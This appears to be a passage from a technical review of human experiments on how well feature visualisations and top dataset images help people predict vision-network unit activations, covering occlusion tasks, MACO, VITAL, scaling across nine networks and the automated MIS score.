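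The extra images raised the score by 18 points for photographs but by only 8 for synthetic images. A likely reason is that viewers can compare nine photographs of different scenes and rule out whatever varies between them. If the photographs show dogs on grass, on a sofa and in snow, viewers can rule out the background. Nine synthetic images also vary, but partly because the optimiser is made to produce images that differ, which can add irrelevant features.

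Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44, meaning a difference this large would often arise by chance). So experience with neural networks doesn't seem to help with this task, and later researchers could reasonably recruit participants online.

Borowski and colleagues also considered the common suspicion that papers on feature visualisation show only the units that look good. In Experiment I, participants did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones. The difference was not significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or for synthetic images (p = 0.18), but it was when the two were combined (p = 0.035). With ten participants and nine hand-picked units, all from the pooling branches, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It does rule out the idea that people can use synthetic images only when the units are carefully selected.

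People's impressions of the synthetic images were mixed. Participants rated, from −100 to +100, how intuitively a set of synthetic images explained a set of photographs that excited the same unit. The ratings were spread widely around a neutral average, even though Olah and colleagues had singled out all three of the rated units as interpretable. Participants in Experiment II rated the same units again at the end, and the ratings had risen significantly for only one. A few participants said that synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of.

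### The crowdsourced replication

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk before running their own experiment. They recruited 130 people for each type of reference, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. They tested only one unit from the 3 by 3 branch of each of the nine modules. They excluded people who failed attention checks, for example by missing two of three trials in which a query was an exact copy of a reference. Participants scored 84 ± 3% with photographs and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images.

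| Experiment | Participants | References in each trial | Photographs | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | 10 | Nine high, nine low | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Experiment II | 23 | One high | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Experiment II | 23 | Nine high, nine low | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Online replication | 260 | Nine high, nine low | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

Photographs seem reliably more helpful than synthetic images, but the size of their advantage is less certain. With a full set of references, photographs lead by 10 to 19 points, and most of the variation comes from the synthetic scores. The gap may vary partly because each participant in Experiment I saw the same units in both conditions and received feedback throughout. Someone who had worked out a unit from its photographs could have used that knowledge when its synthetic images came up. In the online version, each person saw only one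 type of reference, so they couldn't do this, and the gap was about twice as large. But the participants and the selection of units also changed, so this is only one possible explanation.

The replication gives good evidence about how 260 people predict the responses of nine channels in one network, but having more participants doesn't make up for testing so few units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran the same kind of trial on nine networks.

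### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The queries were photographs, so photographic references resembled them in colour, lighting and composition. People given synthetic references had the harder task of imagining what a swirl of fur and eyes would look like in a real scene. The photographic references and the high query also came from the same narrow range of the same ranking. Photographs might therefore help people make better predictions in this task even if they are no better at revealing what the unit detects.

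Borowski and colleagues give two replies to this objection. The first is that people explain a network mainly to understand how its units behave on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right test. The second is that supporters of synthetic images had argued that these images can isolate exactly what a unit responds to because they are free from the constraints of photography. If so, that precision should have helped people predict the unit's responses to photographs, but it didn't help enough.

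The replies are convincing for a researcher who wants to predict how a unit will respond to ordinary pictures. Photographs are more useful for that purpose, whether they provide better information or just make matching easier. But the replies don't show that photographs give a truer idea of what the unit detects, and it's easy to construct a case in which people do better on the task with the more misleading reference images.

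One unit responds to thin dark lines against a bright sky, but its top nine photographs all show sailing boats. The high query, which comes from the same end of the ranking, would most likely be another sailing boat, and the low query would be something else. A person who sees the nine photographs would conclude that the unit detects boats and correctly pick the boat. A person who sees nine synthetic images of dark lines would have a much better idea of what the unit detects, but may well pick the wrong image because they have to notice the rigging in one small part of a photograph. In this case the photographs would produce the higher score even though they suggest the wrong label.

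The result would reverse if the two people were tested on a photograph of power lines and a photograph of a boat moored under trees. Borowski and colleagues didn't include pairs like that, and finding them requires some idea of what the unit detects. The covered photographs used by Zimmermann and colleagues also remove the advantage of overall resemblance, because both queries are versions of the same picture and resemble the references about equally. In that experiment, photographs no longer helped people more than synthetic images did. This is some evidence that overall resemblance contributed to the original result, although predicting the effect of a covered patch is also a different skill.

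### What a correct choice requires

A participant can choose correctly without being able to say what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a trial from Zimmermann and colleagues. The images with high activations have no theme that is easy to put into words, but the images with low activations include corn. The participant can see that the unit doesn't respond to corn, so they can reject the query that belongs with the corn and choose the other.

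Some participants in Experiment I said they did this, and that the choice was trivial if they could recognise the low query. Because of these comments, Borowski and colleagues varied the low references in Experiment II, where including them tended to raise the score. Borowski and colleagues also say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, for reasons that were unclear to them.

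*Capability ≠ Interpretability* includes a control for this strategy that keeps the low references but replaces the high ones with images that carry little or no information about the unit. If the task measured only how well people understand what excites the unit, their accuracy should fall to 50%. Any accuracy above that would come from elimination. The same control would be useful in every experiment of this type. A condition without any references, like the one in Experiment I, can't detect the strategy because it removes the low images too.

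Elimination can't fully explain the advantage of photographs, because they also beat synthetic images when participants saw only high references. But the underlying problem remains in those trials. Two photographs from opposite ends of a ranking of 50,000 usually differ in dozens of ways, and participants need to notice only one relevant difference. Suppose a unit's high references show food and its low references show cats. The unit might respond to food, round plates, warm colours or glossy surfaces. A participant who believes any of these will probably choose a photograph of pizza over one of a cat. A score of 92% therefore shows that people can tell a unit's strongest responses from its weakest, but gives much less information about whether they could write the correct label or predict a response in the middle of the range.

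Borowski and colleagues used whole photographs, or at least their large central squares, as references and didn't crop them to the region that drove the unit. Their experiments therefore don't show whether top patches would work better than whole photographs, because they remove distractions, or worse, because they remove the context that helps a person match one scene with another.

### Why a synthetic image can mislead

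Resemblance between references and queries may explain part of the gap, but there is also evidence that networks process synthetic images differently from photographs. Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs. To make the comparison fairer, they tried stopping the optimisation when the activation reached the photographs' level. The resulting images had very little contrast and showed almost nothing recognisable. So the patterns that people see in the finished images appear only once the activation is far higher than any photograph produces.

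Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how synthetic images and photographs activate the layers before a unit. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in those earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category, because only these units have correct labels that are known in advance.

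For each layer they compared pairs of images. They took the layer's activations for both images and computed the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest and ignores their absolute size. A synthetic image can therefore pass even if it activates everything ten times as strongly, provided that the order is similar. They did this for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same category, two photographs of different categories, and a photograph with the synthetic image of its own category. If $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{syn}}$ are the average correlations for these pairs, then the normalised similarity is

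$$\frac{s_{\text{syn}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and a value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

The value was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same results. Differences in the very first layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. But the low values extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects, where a good synthetic picture of a cat should activate the same units as a photograph of one. The synthetic image seems to activate the "cat" output largely through different units.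 A viewer who recognises whiskers in it therefore can't assume that the network uses whiskers to identify cats in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images is stronger than their evidence supports, at least for the units in the human experiments. They tested units in the last layer, while the human experiments used units throughout the network. An early unit has fewer layers below it in which the processing of synthetic and natural images could diverge. Their measure may also be unreliable in early layers, because its formula divides by a small number if two photographs of cats are hardly more alike there than a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. People who saw only synthetic references scored between 64% and 82%, so those images must have given them some information about responses to photographs.

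Geirhos and colleagues point out that failing the check is evidence against a visualisation method, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the method is trustworthy, since two images can produce similar activations for different reasons. They recommend running the check on every new visualisation method. They also recommend using synthetic images to come up with ideas about a unit rather than to confirm them, and always looking at dataset images as well.

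Geirhos and colleagues also prove that even perfect optimisation can't guarantee accurate predictions of a unit's response. Suppose a researcher knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and that those activations are 10 and 0. The researcher could predict 5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 5. No method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the standard way. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and activations for which the prediction is wrong by at least 5 on some image. The researcher can't even be sure of telling whether an activation is closer to 10 or to 0.

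The proof concerns the worst case, and trained units may be much more predictable than the ones it constructs. The scores of Borowski and colleagues suggest that they are, at least for the most extreme photographs. The argument doesn't favour photographs either, because seeing the highest-ranked ones as well as the optimised image adds only a few more examples of strong responses and leaves the unit's intermediate responses unconstrained.

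### Have newer synthetic images caught up?

Since 2020, researchers have developed methods that produce much more natural-looking images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image to match the mixture of activations that a set of real patches produces in the earlier layers, rather than to maximise the unit's activation.

To visualise a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into patches, run the patches through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations, with no more than one per photograph. For each channel in a few earlier layers, they sort each patch's activations across all positions and average the sorted lists over the patches. They then adjust the pixels of the synthetic image until its own sorted lists match these averages. This discourages the repetition that spoils many older synthetic images. If a real patch contains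 two eyes, for example, a synthetic image with forty has far too many high values in the channels that respond to eyes. They also weight each activation by an estimate of how much it matters to the unit, so the grass behind an animal contributes little if the unit doesn't use it.

VITAL images are easier to recognise, but they are no longer independent of the top patches. If every top patch shows a sailing boat, a boat may appear in the synthetic image too, unless the relevance estimate removes it. Agreement between a VITAL image and the top patches is therefore weaker evidence than if the image had been generated from noise using only the unit's response. VITAL images would probably also do well on the check of Geirhos and colleagues, because the method is designed to produce photograph-like activations in earlier layers. Passing would then be weaker evidence than for a method not designed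 to do this.

Görgün and colleagues ran a three-part study with 58 volunteers. In the first part, participants rated how well a synthetic image of an output category fitted the category's name. In the second, they rated how well images of hidden units matched photographic crops that excite those units. VITAL's images got far more high ratings than those of competing methods in both parts, but they had an advantage in the second because they are made to resemble such crops. The third part is the most relevant to labelling. Participants described an image in their own words without any hint, and a language-processing program measured how close the description came to the true category. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. However, this part used only output categories such as "espresso", which have a correct answer, so it didn't test whether people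 could label a hidden unit.

In a second study, reported in the supplement to *VITAL*, 42 participants made forced choices about nine randomly selected hidden units of ResNet-50. Görgün and colleagues followed the protocol that Zimmermann and colleagues had used for covered photographs. Participants were right in 95.2% of trials with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the method of Olah and colleagues. (MACO is a synthetic method from 2023. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of it on 174 people with covered photographs.) If every participant answered once for each unit and the three methods had equal shares, these percentages would be 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. VITAL's lead over MACO would then be eight answers, or a little under two standard errors. The lead is probably real, but a larger study could find a much smaller one.

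We can't tell whether synthetic images have caught up with photographs by comparing the 95% that people scored with VITAL to the 92% they scored with photographs in Experiment I. Görgün and colleagues tested only synthetic images, and their trials seem to have been easier. People scored 87% in them with the older method of Olah and colleagues, but between 65% and 82% with that method in the earlier experiments that used nine references of each kind. People might have scored 95% or more with photographs too. Adding a group that sees photographs to the same trials would show whether the gap has closed, and it would take only nine units and a few dozen volunteers.

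## Do top images show which part of an image causes the response?

In the forced-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, someone who thinks the rigging unit detects boats can still choose correctly. To separate a cause from the things that usually accompany it, a researcher has to change one part of an image and leave the rest alone. Someone who thinks the unit detects boats would expect its activation to fall when a square covers the hull, while someone who thinks it detects rigging would expect it to fall when the square covers the rigging. Measuring the activation in both cases can show which of them is right.

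Zimmermann and colleagues based their main experiment on this reasoning. If Olah and colleagues were right that synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's response, people who have studied these images should be better at predicting how the response changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

### One photograph, covered in two places

The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1, one from the 3 by 3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each of the nine modules. They were among the randomly chosen units from Experiment I. Each trial worked like this:

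1. The researchers searched about 600,000 ImageNet training photographs for the unit's top images. They took one of the 20 highest as the query and used the next highest as references.
2. They placed a square of 90 by 90 pixels over the query, filled it with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and found the unit's activation for every possible position of the square.
3. They kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square where the activation was lowest and one with the square where it was highest.
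4. The participant saw nine reference images on the left and the two covered copies on the right, with the uncovered original above them. The participant chose the copy that they thought would activate the unit more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

The instructions described a machine that "favours" certain images, without mentioning units or activations, and participants had to choose which copy it would favour more. They therefore had to work out what the references had in common and pick the copy in which more of it was still visible.

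Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the square itself disturbed the network by comparing the network's five most likely categories before and after they covered part of the photograph. The categories agreed for 97.8% of images. This suggests that the square rarely disturbed the network as a whole, but a single unit could still respond to the square's edges without changing the final categories. They also checked that the query rarely had the same ImageNet label as the references, so participants couldn't do well just by matching categories.

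### Five reference conditions

Each crowd worker saw only one of these:

- Synthetic: nine images generated with the method of Olah and colleagues.
- Natural: nine of the unit's top images, shown whole.
- Mixed: five top images and four synthetic images.
- Blurred: the same photographs as in the natural condition, with everything blurred except one square of 90 by 90 pixels. The researchers placed the sharp square where it kept the unit's activation highest.
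- None: no references, only the query and its two covered copies.

The results come from 50 workers in each condition who passed every check, out of 323 who took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers set the checks before collecting data. Workers had to get a whole block of four practice trials right within five attempts, answer at least two of three obvious catch trials correctly, and choose each side at least once. They also had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment. The condition without references had looser time limits and no practice threshold, because its practice trials had no obvious right answer.

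The paper's first two authors also answered every trial in every condition. They knew the task better than anyone, so their scores estimate the best people could do.

### A small gain from any kind of reference

Without references, workers chose correctly in 60 ± 3% of trials. With references, they scored between 66% and 68%, depending on the kind. (For synthetic images, the paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% and its results section 67 ± 4%.) Every kind of reference improved accuracy significantly, but the differences between kinds were not significant.

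If people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, the references supplied it in about one extra trial in seven.

Photographs had a 19-point lead in the online replication of the older task, but no such lead here. Each score has a margin of error of three to five points, so the experiment could easily miss a lead of about five points in either direction. Geirhos and colleagues later cited both human studies as showing that people predict better with photographs. That is true of the replication by Zimmermann and colleagues, but not of their task with covered photographs.

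Lack of effort seems unlikely to explain the workers' low scores, since the two experts scored only one to six points higher. Workers also took about four to nine seconds per trial, and they took longer when there were references to study, which suggests that they were looking at the references.

The gain over the condition without references is less certain than it looks. Workers who saw references had to pass a practice test that the others didn't, so the test may have selected slightly more able people. The experts' scores avoid this problem, but the experts answered the trials without references first and then saw the same photographs again in the other conditions, so familiarity could have raised their later scores.

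Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often people made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest average was 0.40. For two people who each choose left half the time, a kappa of 0.40 means agreeing on 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. People who saw whole photographs agreed with each other more than people who saw synthetic images. The researchers suggest that photographs are more familiar, so people pick up the same information from them.

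### How far common sense goes

Workers without references still beat chance by ten points, so the covered photographs contain clues of their own. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four simple rules that ignore the unit completely:

- choose the copy whose centre is more visible;
- choose the copy that hides less of the main object;
- choose the copy whose square covers the plainer region, measured by how much the pixel values vary;
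- choose the copy whose square covers the less eye-catching region, as predicted by a model of where people look.

The main-object rule and the plain-region rule both scored 63%, three to five points below people who had studied nine references. A researcher who had never looked at the unit could score nearly as well as those people by assuming that it responds to the main object.

The score for the main-object rule depends on how the answers of the people applying it are combined. Three of the paper's authors marked by hand which square covered more of the main object. In 58 of the 180 photographs they couldn't give a clear answer, so the researchers filled those in at random. The 63% figure is the average of the three people's scores. If the three vote on each photograph instead, the rule scores 70 ± 2%, which is higher than the average worker with any kind of reference. But voting cancels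 out some individual mistakes, so 63% is the fairer comparison with a single worker.

Of the three rules that could be compared with people trial by trial, the eye-catching rule agreed most with workers' choices. Workers may have relied on it even when they could see the references. The rule often works because a network trained to name objects tends to use the same parts of a photograph that people look at. This makes a correct answer hard to interpret, since a person who says that covering the dog's head will lower the activation may have learned this from the references or may just know that heads matter in pictures of dogs.

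### Does it help to show only the patch?

The blurred condition is this experiment's closest test of top patches. It blurs everything in each top image except the part that does most to keep the unit active. Workers who saw the blurred photographs did no better than those who saw whole ones. If irrelevant scenery were the main thing that misleads people about whole photographs, blurring it should have raised the score.

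*PURE* (2024), which presents a method for separating the different things that one unit responds to, calls it crucial to crop top images to the part that matters. Its evidence is a visual comparison of full, cropped and masked images for three neighbouring neurons, in which the cropped images have fewer distractions. Cropped images may well be easier to name, but clearer images don't necessarily help anyone predict the unit's behaviour.

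The blurred photographs may not have helped because a 90-pixel square can still show a dog's eye, snout and fur together, so removing the sofa behind the dog doesn't show which of the three matters. Crops like those in *PURE*, which follow a map of the important pixels for each neuron, could be tighter. Another possible reason is that blurring removes context that people use to recognise what is in the patch. The difficulty may also lie in the query. If people can't judge which of two covered copies has lost more of a pattern, better references won't help them, whether those are patches, whole photographs or synthetic images. This would also explain why all four kinds of reference gave nearly the same score.

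Pointing to a fixed square in each photograph gave no clear gain on this task and no sign of harm. This result doesn't show that cropping is useless.

### Could a perfect label have scored much higher?

The two copies of a photograph sometimes produce almost the same activation. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with the relative difference

$$d = \frac{a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

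where $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ are the activations of the two copies and $a_{\text{original}}$ is the activation of the uncovered photograph. If the original gives 10 and the copies give 8.6 and 8.3, then $d$ is only 0.03.

Some units should show small differences because the experiment used each channel's mean activation. If a unit responds to gravel and the query shows gravel from edge to edge, the square covers 16% of the photograph and hides about the same amount of gravel wherever it is placed, so even a person who knows exactly what the unit detects would have to guess.

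The relative difference $d$ varied widely between trials, although the researchers had chosen some of the most activating photographs for each unit. Accuracy tended to rise with $d$, especially for units in the pooling branch. The average of about 67% therefore mixes trials that a participant with a perfect label could answer with trials that they couldn't, and nobody knows how high such a participant would have scored. The unanswerable trials also pull accuracy in every condition towards 50%, which hides differences between conditions. Comparing only trials with a large $d$ would better test which references help.

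Accuracy usually depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference. One unit in the eighth module, which seemed to respond to yellow and black, was easy with every kind of reference. For one unit in the second module, people scored clearly below 50%, so something in its trials misled them.

The size of the square also limits which explanations the experiment can distinguish. If a dog's face in the query is 90 pixels wide or less, the square can hide all of it, including the eyes. People who think the unit responds to the eye and people who think it responds to the whole face would then make the same correct choice. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether people know roughly where the cause is, but a poor test of the fine distinctions for which Olah and colleagues recommended synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using occluders of one size and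 shape limits how precisely they can cover the important part of an image.

They conclude that synthetic images give people no more causal understanding than much simpler alternatives do. The evidence supports this for coarse causes in these 18 units, although it doesn't rule out a small difference. The units come from two of the four branches of one network from 2014, and a smaller or better-shaped occluder might give a different result.

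### The MACO experiment

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a similar task to test a new kind of synthetic image in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Their method, MACO, fixes each magnitude at its average over real photographs and optimises only the phases. This prevents the fine-grained noise that spoils many synthetic images, because that noise needs unusually strong short waves.

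The experiment had 191 online participants, but the analysis excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant was in one of four groups: MACO images, MACO images with a transparency mask that fades out the less important areas, images made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or no references. No group saw photographs as references, so the experiment can't show whether MACO images are better than top images.

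The units came from the output layers of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer), and each stood for a named category, such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". There were 19 categories, so each person completed 57 trials.

Fel and colleagues first placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. In a pilot with 42 people, even participants without references were right in 83% of trials, because the square that left the activation high was often on the background. Fel and colleagues therefore kept one square where it lowered the activation most, but placed the other over an object of a different category or another part of the same object.

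With this harder version, both MACO groups did significantly better than the group without references and the group with the older synthetic images. The older images were not significantly better than nothing. Fel and colleagues report the differences in log-odds, which are hard to picture, so the last column below shows what each one would mean if people without references scored 60%. (That baseline is only an illustration, borrowed from Zimmermann and colleagues.)

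| References | Log-odds above no references | Odds of a correct choice multiplied by | Score if the baseline were 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, no mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |
| MACO, with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| Older synthetic images | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |

The value of 0.26 is MACO's lead over no references minus its reported lead over the older images. Zimmermann and colleagues found a gain of about the same size, from 60% to 67%, which is a difference of 0.30 in log-odds. So the two experiments agree better than their conclusions suggest. The older synthetic images probably help a little, and only one experiment had enough evidence to detect the effect.

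MACO's larger gain may not carry over to hidden units. An output unit for "peacock" has a familiar name, and a person who recognises a peacock in the synthetic image only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is more visible. With a hidden unit, the person first has to work out what the unit might detect, which is the hard part of labelling. *Sparks of Explainability* also objects that single neurons may be the wrong thing to test, and proposes repeating the experiment with meaningful directions in a layer's activations, each of which combines many neurons.

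### Later tests

Görgün and colleagues used the same kind of task to test VITAL, and people scored high with every method on the nine hidden units. On four output units, people were right in 100% of trials with VITAL, 93% with MACO and 90% with the older synthetic images. The study reports no group that worked without reference images. This is a serious gap, because people in Fel and colleagues' pilot reached 83% on output units without any. The query photographs alone could therefore account for much of a score of 90% or even 100%.

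*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes another way to make the choice hard, for 50 units of InceptionV1. The two options are crops that resemble a target image about equally, as measured by activations in the unit's layer, but only one activates the unit, so overall resemblance can't decide the answer. The crops come from different photographs, though, and can differ in many ways at once. A correct choice is therefore better evidence of an ability to predict the unit's response than of an understanding of what causes it.

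*Capability ≠ Interpretability* took a more direct approach by asking participants to click where they expected to find a feature in a new photograph. The features came from sparse autoencoders applied to a vision transformer. Participants first studied nine top images for the feature, heatmaps showing where it was active in each, and a MACO image. The researchers then compared each click with a heatmap of the new photograph, made by hiding random parts of it and recording how the feature's activation changed. The scoring was therefore based on interventions, although participants didn't have to predict the effect of one.

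A click on a pixel with the heatmap's average value scores 50, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 100. Median scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86. If 60% of a photograph's pixels are below the heatmap's average, for example, a click that scores 86 is on a pixel hotter than about 89% of them all. People did best with networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas.

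These scores can't be compared directly with the 67% in the covered-photograph task, because the two scales measure different things. Participants could also follow a version of the main-object rule and always click on the most prominent object, which would probably score above 50 because objects tend to be hotter on the heatmap than the sky behind them. The scores also depend on the heatmap method. With a second method, the same clicks scored between 58 and 74. Every participant saw the top images, the heatmaps and the synthetic image together, so the experiment can't show how much the top images contributed. Some participants could have learned where to click from the heatmaps alone.

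## Does the finding hold for other networks and for less extreme images?

The first comparison of photographs with synthetic images used one network, InceptionV1, and took its query images from the two ends of each unit's ranking. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the same forced-choice task on nine networks, and for two of them also used query images closer to the middle of the ranking. People did about equally well on all nine networks, but much worse when the query images were less extreme.

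### Nine networks

The smallest network was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network, with 89 million. The others included wider and deeper convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Two of the designs also had a CLIP version, trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of ImageNet's roughly one million photographs. ResNet-50 had a third version, trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations to an image designed to make a network misclassify it.

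For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, until they had at least 84 units. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured late layers, which usually have the most units. Thirty people judged each unit, and different people saw different photographs for it. The share of correct answers is the unit's interpretability score. The study covered 767 units and collected 133,310 responses, but the analysis used only the 76,000 that passed every quality check. The checks excluded workers who seemed inattentive, for example because they missed more than one of five obvious trials or finished in under 135 seconds.

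With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on average for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly below GoogLeNet. Networks that classified ImageNet images more accurately were no easier to understand from photographs.

Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all seven networks where the researchers compared the two. They left out the two vision transformers because they found no sound way to make synthetic images for them. The usual settings for synthetic images had been tuned on GoogLeNet, which could have disadvantaged the other networks. So the researchers set the optimiser separately for each unit, and looked for the most varied set of images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Synthetic images helped significantly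 more for the adversarially robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, but photographs still helped far more.

When the reference images were photographs, people's confident answers were more often right than their unconfident ones in almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most, so people who misread a synthetic image often didn't realize it.

The study's title says that scale alone does not improve interpretability. Its sample was large enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between two networks, which the researchers considered the smallest difference of practical importance, but it could easily have missed a gain of four or five points. With only nine networks, which differ in several ways at once, it is also hard to separate the effects of size, design and training data. The study gives good evidence that bigger networks had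 not become much easier to understand unit by unit, but weaker evidence that size has no effect at all.

Interpretability varied far more between units in the same network than between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that would predict which units are easy to understand. They reasoned that a unit might be easier to understand if its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, because people can then see what it responds to. But the local contrast of a unit's activation maps correlated only weakly with its interpretability score in every network, between −0.24 and 0.14. So a compact active region, which makes a top patch easy to cut out, doesn't seem to make the unit easier to understand. Units that were active on only a few images were also no easier to understand.

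### Moving the queries away from the extremes

In the standard version of the task, the high query came just after the references in the unit's ranking, around 190th among roughly 1.28 million training photographs. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with high queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations and correspondingly less extreme low queries. They kept the references at the extremes.

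The table converts these percentiles into approximate ranks. Its last column shows how far apart the two queries would be if the unit's activations followed a bell curve. Real activations don't follow one exactly, so these distances are only a rough guide.

| Version | High query | Approximate rank of the high query | Distance between queries, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | 190 | 7.2 |
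| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,800 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 64,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 192,000 | 2.1 |

Accuracy with photographs dropped steeply between the easy and medium versions and continued to fall as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic images it was already close to the 50% of guessing in the medium version. The researchers didn't test synthetic images on harder queries, because people had already scored fairly low with them in the easy version. (They plot these accuracies without listing the figures.)

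This is the most important result for anyone who labels units from top images. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 photographs. Most people who label a unit "dog face" would expect the label to hold for that photograph too, not just for the top 200. But participants who had studied nine top and nine bottom images were much worse at picking out such a photograph than at picking out the most extreme ones. What they had learned from the extremes did not carry over to ordinary responses, or even to fairly strong ones.

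The medium task may be too hard even for people who understand the unit well. This worry is more reasonable for the very hard version, where the two queries may produce fairly similar activations, than for the medium version, where one query is in the top 1% and the other in the bottom 1%. Still, nobody gave participants a correct description of a unit and measured how they did on the same queries, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from poor understanding and how much from the difficulty of applying a good description.

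Zimmermann and colleagues also considered whether the test was unfair. If a unit behaves differently at the very top of its range than it does lower down, references from the top would be useless for judging queries from further down. They plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, which they took as a sign that the harder queries belong to the same kind of behaviour. This is weak evidence, because a unit's responses to cats and to cars could overlap and produce a single hump. The plotted units also came from a network that wasn't in the harder test. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't support relying on top images, because a label based on them would miss whatever else the unit responds to at the 95th percentile.

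The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones that held up in the harder versions. A researcher therefore can't use a high score at the extremes to select units whose labels will work more widely. (By an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were the same at every level of difficulty, but the decline looked the same for those 63.)

### Replacing the participants with a program

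Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that does the same task by measuring how similar the images look. They call its result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

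The program uses a perceptual similarity measure called DreamSim, which combines several vision networks and was fine-tuned to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. For each trial, the program does the following:

1. It measures the similarity between a query and each of the nine high references, and averages the results. It does the same with the nine low references.
2. It subtracts the second average from the first. A positive difference means that the query looks more like the high references.
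3. It repeats this for the other query and subtracts the low query's difference from the high query's.
4. It turns the result into a probability of choosing correctly, using the sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The MIS is the average of this probability over 20 trials for the same unit. Write $f(q,e)$ for the similarity of a query $q$ to a reference $e$, $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the high and low references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the high and low queries. Then

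$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}f(q,e),\qquad \Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right),\qquad \mathrm{MIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

with $N=20$ and $\alpha=0.16$. The constant $\alpha$ controls how confident the program is for a given difference in similarity. It is the only number that the researchers fitted to human answers, and they used just 5% of the units to do so. (It has to divide. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above about 0.66, and many units score much higher.)

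Here is one trial with made-up similarities:

| Query | Average similarity to high references | Average similarity to low references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Low | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.04 |

The differences are 0.24 apart. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the program has an 82% chance of choosing correctly. If both queries resembled the two sets of references equally, the probability would be 50%.

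### How well it predicts people's scores

Across the units in the nine-network study, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Each human score is the average of only about 30 answers, so for a unit with a true score of 80%, the standard error is about seven points. The researchers estimated from simulated answers that this noise would limit any measure to a correlation of about 0.82. The MIS therefore predicts the human scores almost as well as the data allow.

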